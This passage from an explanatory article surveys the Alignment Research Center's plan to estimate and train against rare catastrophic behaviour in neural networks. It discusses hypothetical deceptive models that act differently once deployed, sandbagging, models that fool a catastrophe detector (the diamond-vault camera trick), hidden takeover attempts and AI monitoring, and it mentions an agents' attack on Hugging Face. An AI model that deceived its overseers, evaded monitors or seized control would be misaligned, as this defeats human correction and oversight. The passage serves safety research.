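| Source of the estimate | Sampled inputs, with some use of the weights | Weights only |
| Range tested | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁵ | Seven bands, each covering a factor of ten |
| Error measure | Itakura–Saito loss | Squared error relative to the probability, within each band |
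| Best method | Importance sampling | Cumulant propagation |

The fully mechanistic method has succeeded only on random weights, and sampling gave the best results in Wu and Hilton's test on trained weights. We can't tell from the two tests how cumulant propagation compares with importance sampling, because Wu and colleagues did not use the latter as a baseline. Importance sampling might have done well on their networks, since it could shift the Gaussian inputs towards the threshold.

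Neither test provides much evidence about current language models, which are far larger than a four-layer transformer. Wu and Hilton acknowledge that real inputs are not strings of independent tokens, and that a developer could block a single dangerous token. They are worried about harmful behaviour that would take place over long stretches of text or many actions. In principle, their definition covers this, because C can be another model that checks the output, for example for buggy code. But nobody has a formula for how that second model classifies outputs, so the estimator would have to analyse it as well.

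Larger models would also make the estimates harder to check. Running a tiny model four billion times is feasible, but doing the same with a large model that writes long answers would take an enormous amount of compute. Checking an estimate of 10⁻¹² to within 10 per cent by plain sampling would take 10¹⁴ runs of any model.

### Forecasts and searches over whole answers

Other researchers have used samples to study rare failures in complete answers. Parulekar and Liu describe three such projects. *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* (2025), by Erik Jones and colleagues, measures how likely each question in a small test set is to produce a bad answer when asked repeatedly. It then uses extreme value theory, the statistics of record highs, to predict how the risk grows as the model receives far more questions. Engineers use the same theory to estimate the worst flood in a thousand years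 from a much shorter record.

*Estimating tail risks in language model output distributions* (2026), by Rico Angell and colleagues, estimates how often a single question leads to a harmful answer. They alter the model's activations to make harmful answers more common, then reweight the answers to match the original model. According to Parulekar and Liu, this method takes far fewer samples than asking the original model repeatedly. *Rare event analysis of large language models* (2026), by Jake McAllister Dorman and colleagues, instead searches for rare answers with a random walk through complete texts.

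These projects study behaviour much closer to what people worry about than a single unlikely token. But a forecast from tested questions assumes that untested ones follow the same pattern. If a model misbehaves only after a trigger that resembles nothing in the test set, the test results give no information about it. Reweighting answers to one question also can't reveal that a different question is dangerous.

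## Training against an estimate and detecting anomalies

ARC wants to estimate the probability of a catastrophe so that developers can train a model to reduce that probability. Ordinary training lowers a model's average loss on sampled inputs. Mechanistic training applies gradient descent to an estimate of the loss computed from the weights, so in principle it could change how the model behaves on inputs that nobody has tried.

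### The plan

The Alignment Research Center starts from a simple scheme built on its catastrophe detector. The detector C, which returns 1 for a catastrophic output of the model M and 0 otherwise, could be a team of existing AI models that investigate M's work at length. If D is a distribution over inputs, the probability of a catastrophe is

E[C(M(x))], with x drawn from D.

Training simultaneously adjusts M to lower this number and D to raise it, so D keeps moving towards the inputs on which M is most dangerous.

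Sampling can also miss rare events during training. Suppose one input in a billion leads to a catastrophe, and the developers assign each catastrophe a loss of one billion, so that catastrophes add 1 to the expected loss. A training run with 100 million samples has about a 10 per cent chance of including such an input. In the other 90 per cent of runs, the danger has no effect on the weights. An estimator that calculated the probability of catastrophe from the weights could also provide the gradient of that probability, so every training step could reduce the risk. Wu and colleagues expect that a model trained this way could avoid a dangerous event much more reliably, even if the event never happened during training.

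Some dangerous inputs are impossible to sample. ARC's example is the two factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody is known to have factored. A model that misbehaved only when it saw them would pass every test. ARC wants D to be flexible enough to cover such inputs.

Mechanistic training might also help with a deceptive model that misbehaves only in real use. In an example from Gabriel Wu, the model detects that it is no longer in training from the dates on newspaper headlines. On the training inputs, its outputs would match those of a well-behaved model, so a loss that depends only on those outputs would be the same for both. A mechanistic estimate of the loss over a distribution that included later dates could be higher for the deceptive model, because its weights contain the mechanism that checks the dates. Gradient descent could then weaken that mechanism.

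Deception would show up as a change in the estimator's predictions rather than as an explicit label. In the discussion of *Returning to ARC*, Christiano explains this with a chess program that sometimes chooses to play badly. The estimator would give the program a lower chance of winning in the games where it wasn't trying. Similarly, the estimated probability that an investigation would find something badly wrong should rise sharply when a model begins an attempt to take over.

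### Experiments with mechanistic training

Wu and colleagues tested mechanistic training on distillation, in which one network, the student, learns to copy another, the teacher. The teacher had random weights and four hidden layers of 16 neurons, while the student had four hidden layers of 8. If A is one of the teacher's outputs and B is the student's version of it, their average squared difference is

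E[(A − B)²] = (E[A] − E[B])² + Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B).

Covariance propagation can estimate every term on the right. The researchers treated the two networks as a single network with 24 neurons per layer and gave both halves the same input. They compared training against this estimate with ordinary training on 36 sampled inputs per step, which took about the same compute.

After 256 steps, both students had learned some of the teacher's behaviour, but mechanistic training was slightly less efficient. One reason may be that the estimates have weaker guarantees for trained weights. Another may be that mechanistic estimates can be wrong in the same direction at every step, while sampling errors vary between steps and partly cancel. If each of 256 steps has an error of 0.1, the total error is typically about 1.6 when the signs are random, but 25.6 when they are all the same. Wu and colleagues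 leave a remedy to future work.

Gabriel Wu had more success in his thesis with small recurrent networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list, the same task as in AlgZoo. He wanted to train them directly for accuracy, which is impossible with ordinary gradient descent on samples. Suppose a classifier answers "positive" when x is above 0.5, but the correct threshold is 0. It misclassifies a sampled input of 0.3, and still does if the threshold moves to 0.49, so the sample gives a gradient of zero. But if x is a standard Gaussian, the exact accuracy is 81 per cent, and moving the threshold to 0.49 raises it by about 0.35 percentage points. A formula for the accuracy therefore gives a nonzero gradient that can be used for training.

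The usual solution is to train on cross-entropy, a loss that falls as the model gives the right answer a higher probability. But when a network is too small to do the task perfectly, the weights with the lowest cross-entropy may not have the highest accuracy.

Wu's method divides the possible inputs into regions according to which numbers are largest and second-largest and which neurons are active. Four numbers and three hidden neurons give up to 49,152 regions. It approximates the inputs in each region with a Gaussian and splits the region in two at each ReLU, depending on whether the neuron is active. It keeps only the most probable regions, then estimates how often the network gives the right answer in each.

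Training on this estimate often produced more accurate networks than training on cross-entropy alone, although some sampling-based methods did even better. This is one of the few successes of deductive estimates on trained networks. But Wu designed the estimator around the structure of this task, so the result gives little reason to expect similar success on networks in general.

Fischer and colleagues ran the only one of these experiments that uses real data, training on a standard collection of handwritten digits called MNIST. Their method avoids running each image through the network, but it relies on means and covariances, which leave out much of the information in the images.

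None of these experiments trained a network to avoid a rare event, though that is the main safety reason for mechanistic training. Cumulant propagation has estimated the probability of rare events well in random networks, but its estimate can become inaccurate once training starts to lower the estimate.

### Fooling the detector

A model that is smarter than the detector might learn to produce catastrophic outputs that the detector classifies as safe. Training against the detector would then reward deception. ARC proposes to solve this with mechanistic anomaly detection, which flags an input when the model gets a good result for a different reason than it did in training.

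Gabriel Wu explains the idea with an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. Given a threat x, such as a robber, the model M proposes a series of actions. A second program, P, predicts what the vault's camera will show at the end of the day, and a third, R, returns 1 if the predicted picture shows a diamond. During training M always scores 1, because the diamond really stays in the vault.

One day M responds to a complicated robbery with actions that nobody understands. The predicted picture still shows a diamond, but M may be planning to put a cardboard picture of a diamond in front of the camera while the robbers take the real one. To find out, Wu suggests using a heuristic estimator G:

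1. Find an explanation π of the good results in training, so that G(E[R(P(x, M(x)))] | π) is close to 1.
2. For the new threat x*, calculate G(R(P(x*, M(x*))) | π), using the same explanation.
3. If this is also close to 1, carry out the actions. If it is much lower, reject them, even though the predicted picture shows a diamond.

The explanation from training might cover trap doors, robbers and the fact that a diamond in the vault appears on camera. It should leave out the effect of holding a picture in front of the lens, so it would not predict the good result in the new case. But an explanation that covered everything in the programs would also account for this trick, so Wu suggests limiting the explanation to the steps needed to explain the training results.

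The test would also raise false alarms, because a new but legitimate way of stopping robbers needs a new explanation too. Wu suggests installing several cameras. Tampering can make their pictures disagree, while a legitimate security measure should not interfere with the cameras. The system would flag a case only if some explanation of the training results led the estimator to predict that the cameras would disagree. Wu acknowledges that nobody has a formal definition of which anomalies are harmful.

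The Alignment Research Center would build this test into training. Let A(x) be 1 if the detector returns 0 for an unusual reason, and 0 otherwise. Training would then minimize the average of

max{C(M(x)), A(x)}.

The model would be penalized for causing a catastrophe and for fooling the detector. The detector would still have to be good enough that the model could fool it only on purpose. Otherwise, fooling it by accident might be one of the usual reasons for a good score.

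In the Alignment Research Center's 2026 overview, Winer says that nobody has turned anomaly detection into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. He can't explain how it would work, and he doubts that anyone else at ARC can. Many of his colleagues remain optimistic, but they have mostly put the idea on hold while they try to explain why models get a low loss. ARC does not yet have a working method for handling a model smart enough to evade the detector.

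### Defining a catastrophe

The plan also requires a mathematical definition of a catastrophe. Any detector technically provides one, since a computer program is a mathematical object, but training against a detector is useful only if the outcomes it flags are the ones people care about.

In his overview, Winer asks for a function that scores a model's outputs, or the resulting states of the world, by how good they are. The function needs a precise definition, but it could be far too slow to run. Winer doubts that any short list of rules could capture morality. He thinks the best current plans defer to the user's future judgement, or to the model's guess about what an idealized version of the user would conclude. But the model could then get a high score by changing the user's opinion instead of improving the world. Winer considers this the most neglected part of ARC's agenda, and expects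 that ARC won't be able to test any solution for years.

A commenter on *Returning to ARC* doubts that a model's computation contains the information needed to judge whether the model is aligned. The same literal response to an instruction can be helpful in one situation and negligent in another, depending on what the person wanted and on facts outside the model. A complete explanation of the model would not show which differences between situations matter. The commenter accepts that an explanation could help check narrower properties, such as whether a system took an irreversible action without asking.

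This objection is weaker against a plan to prevent catastrophes than against a plan to make AI do what people want in general. People disagree about what counts as good help, but they would agree about many catastrophes if they saw them. However, a capable model might hide the evidence.

Christiano hopes to approach the problem in stages. ARC is working on computations, which already have precise definitions, and plans to move on to things people can observe. The hardest stage concerns facts that nobody observes directly, such as whether the diamond is really in the vault. He would define the diamond's presence as whatever causes certain regular patterns in the observations, but says this account is far from complete.

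To detect a hidden takeover, he suggests using the estimator to predict what people would find in an investigation that never happens, where they shut down all AI systems and look for evidence at the most incriminating moment. He thinks reliable predictions of this kind would achieve most of what ARC wants. They would still miss a takeover that left no evidence.

### Errors that training could exploit

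Gradient descent on an estimate can lower the estimate without lowering the true risk. Suppose the detector returns 1 when some number z is above 3, and the estimator assumes that z is Gaussian and tracks only its mean and variance. Here are two networks that training might choose between:

| Distribution of z | Estimated risk | True risk |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Gaussian | 0.00135 | 0.00135 |
| 5 for 1% of inputs, −5 for another 1%, otherwise 0 | 0.00001 | 0.01 |

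The second network is more than seven times as dangerous, but its estimate is over a hundred times lower, so training would favor it. A few hundred samples would reveal this error, but not a similar one in which z reached 5 on only one input in a billion.

Another commenter on *Returning to ARC* asked why a model that learns to game behavioural tests would not also learn to game the explanation. Christiano replied that a model can behave in training just as a well-behaved model would, but a mechanistic loss depends on how the model reaches its outputs. ARC would also analyse whether its method still worked on a model that was deliberately trying to get a low loss. ARC does not yet have a general method for trained networks that it could analyse in this way.

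The "train and explain" conjecture formally applies here, because it is meant to hold for every training algorithm. But if the model trains on the estimate, each change to the weights depends on the current explanation, so the explaining algorithm would have to explain a process that it also influences. Matching the accuracy of sampling would not be enough either, because an estimator that is only as accurate as a billion samples can still miss an event with a probability of one in a trillion. ARC hopes to do far better than sampling on trained networks, but has not shown that it can.

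### The cost for a large model

Christiano says ARC is prepared to abandon any method of finding explanations if it scales worse than training. This is a rule for choosing which methods to pursue, and nobody knows whether any method can satisfy it for a leading AI model.

The full plan would also take more compute than explaining M, because the estimator has to analyse the detector too, and a detector made from several large AI models could require more compute than M. The lack of training records for existing models would be a problem for the detector as well. Searching for dangerous input distributions would take further compute. The total is hard to estimate from the distillation experiment, because its networks had at most 16 neurons per layer.

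### Christiano's bet and the alternatives

In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano presents the research as a backup in case more conventional methods fail. He thinks most current alignment work tries to influence how models generalize, stop them from doing harm, or detect when they are misaligned. He guesses there is a 20 to 30 per cent chance that existing methods will fail before AI becomes broadly superhuman. For instance, capable models might always learn to do whatever training rewards, no matter how developers adjust the training. People might also become unable to recognize a malicious action even when another AI points it out.

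If that happened, developers could try to slow down and look for something better, but Christiano expects this to give them months or years rather than decades. Researchers would be busy with immediate threats, and AI systems might still be poor at the conceptual work. He therefore wants to develop an alternative now.

Christiano gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of reaching its ambitious goals, which would require it to explain trained models automatically and efficiently, extend its methods to real data, and answer questions about a model's behaviour that sampling can't. He estimates that ARC's work over the next few years will reduce the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of per cent of its current level, for example from 20 per cent to 19.6 per cent. If all of that benefit came from the 10 per cent chance of full success, success would have to remove about a fifth of the risk. Both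 estimates are his personal judgements about an organization he runs, and he does not show how he arrived at them.

One commenter thought he was too generous to existing methods, arguing that most alignment work at AI companies is building training environments loosely associated with good behaviour, and that no current technique has a realistic chance of scaling much further. If this is right, a backup is more necessary, but ARC's is no more likely to work.

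Another commenter predicted that ARC's plan would fail, comparing it to a bet that P = NP, which would mean that any problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. The reply was that the plan might fail but had little to do with P = NP. ARC only needs the explanation of a trained network to be not much harder to find than the network itself, which doesn't require every explanation to be easy to find.

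Other commenters raised problems that the post does not discuss. A compact explanation of how an AI does something might help people build more capable AI. The plan also might not cover models that keep learning after release, or groups of agents that interact over long periods. As an example of such interaction, a commenter cited the 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

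Developers can use nearer-term methods without first explaining the model's weights, and Gabriel Wu describes two of them. Researchers can test a model by giving it realistic opportunities to misbehave. They can also have other AI systems monitor its work, so that it can't cause a catastrophe without getting caught. But training a model on such tests may only teach it to recognize them, and a sufficiently capable system might defeat any monitoring.

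Christiano accepts much of the case for working on existing methods. He estimates a 70 to 80 per cent chance that they could work in principle. But he thinks it fairly likely that an AI takeover will happen even though they could have worked, because developers don't apply them well enough. He calls the room for improvement in existing methods one of the main arguments against working on a project like ARC. But ARC is so small that it takes few people away from that work.

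Matolcsi is far more pessimistic than Christiano about the full plan, but Christiano thinks a failure could become clear within 6 to 12 months. The AlgZoo networks are an obvious place to look for progress because they are so small that ARC could not blame a failure there on model size.
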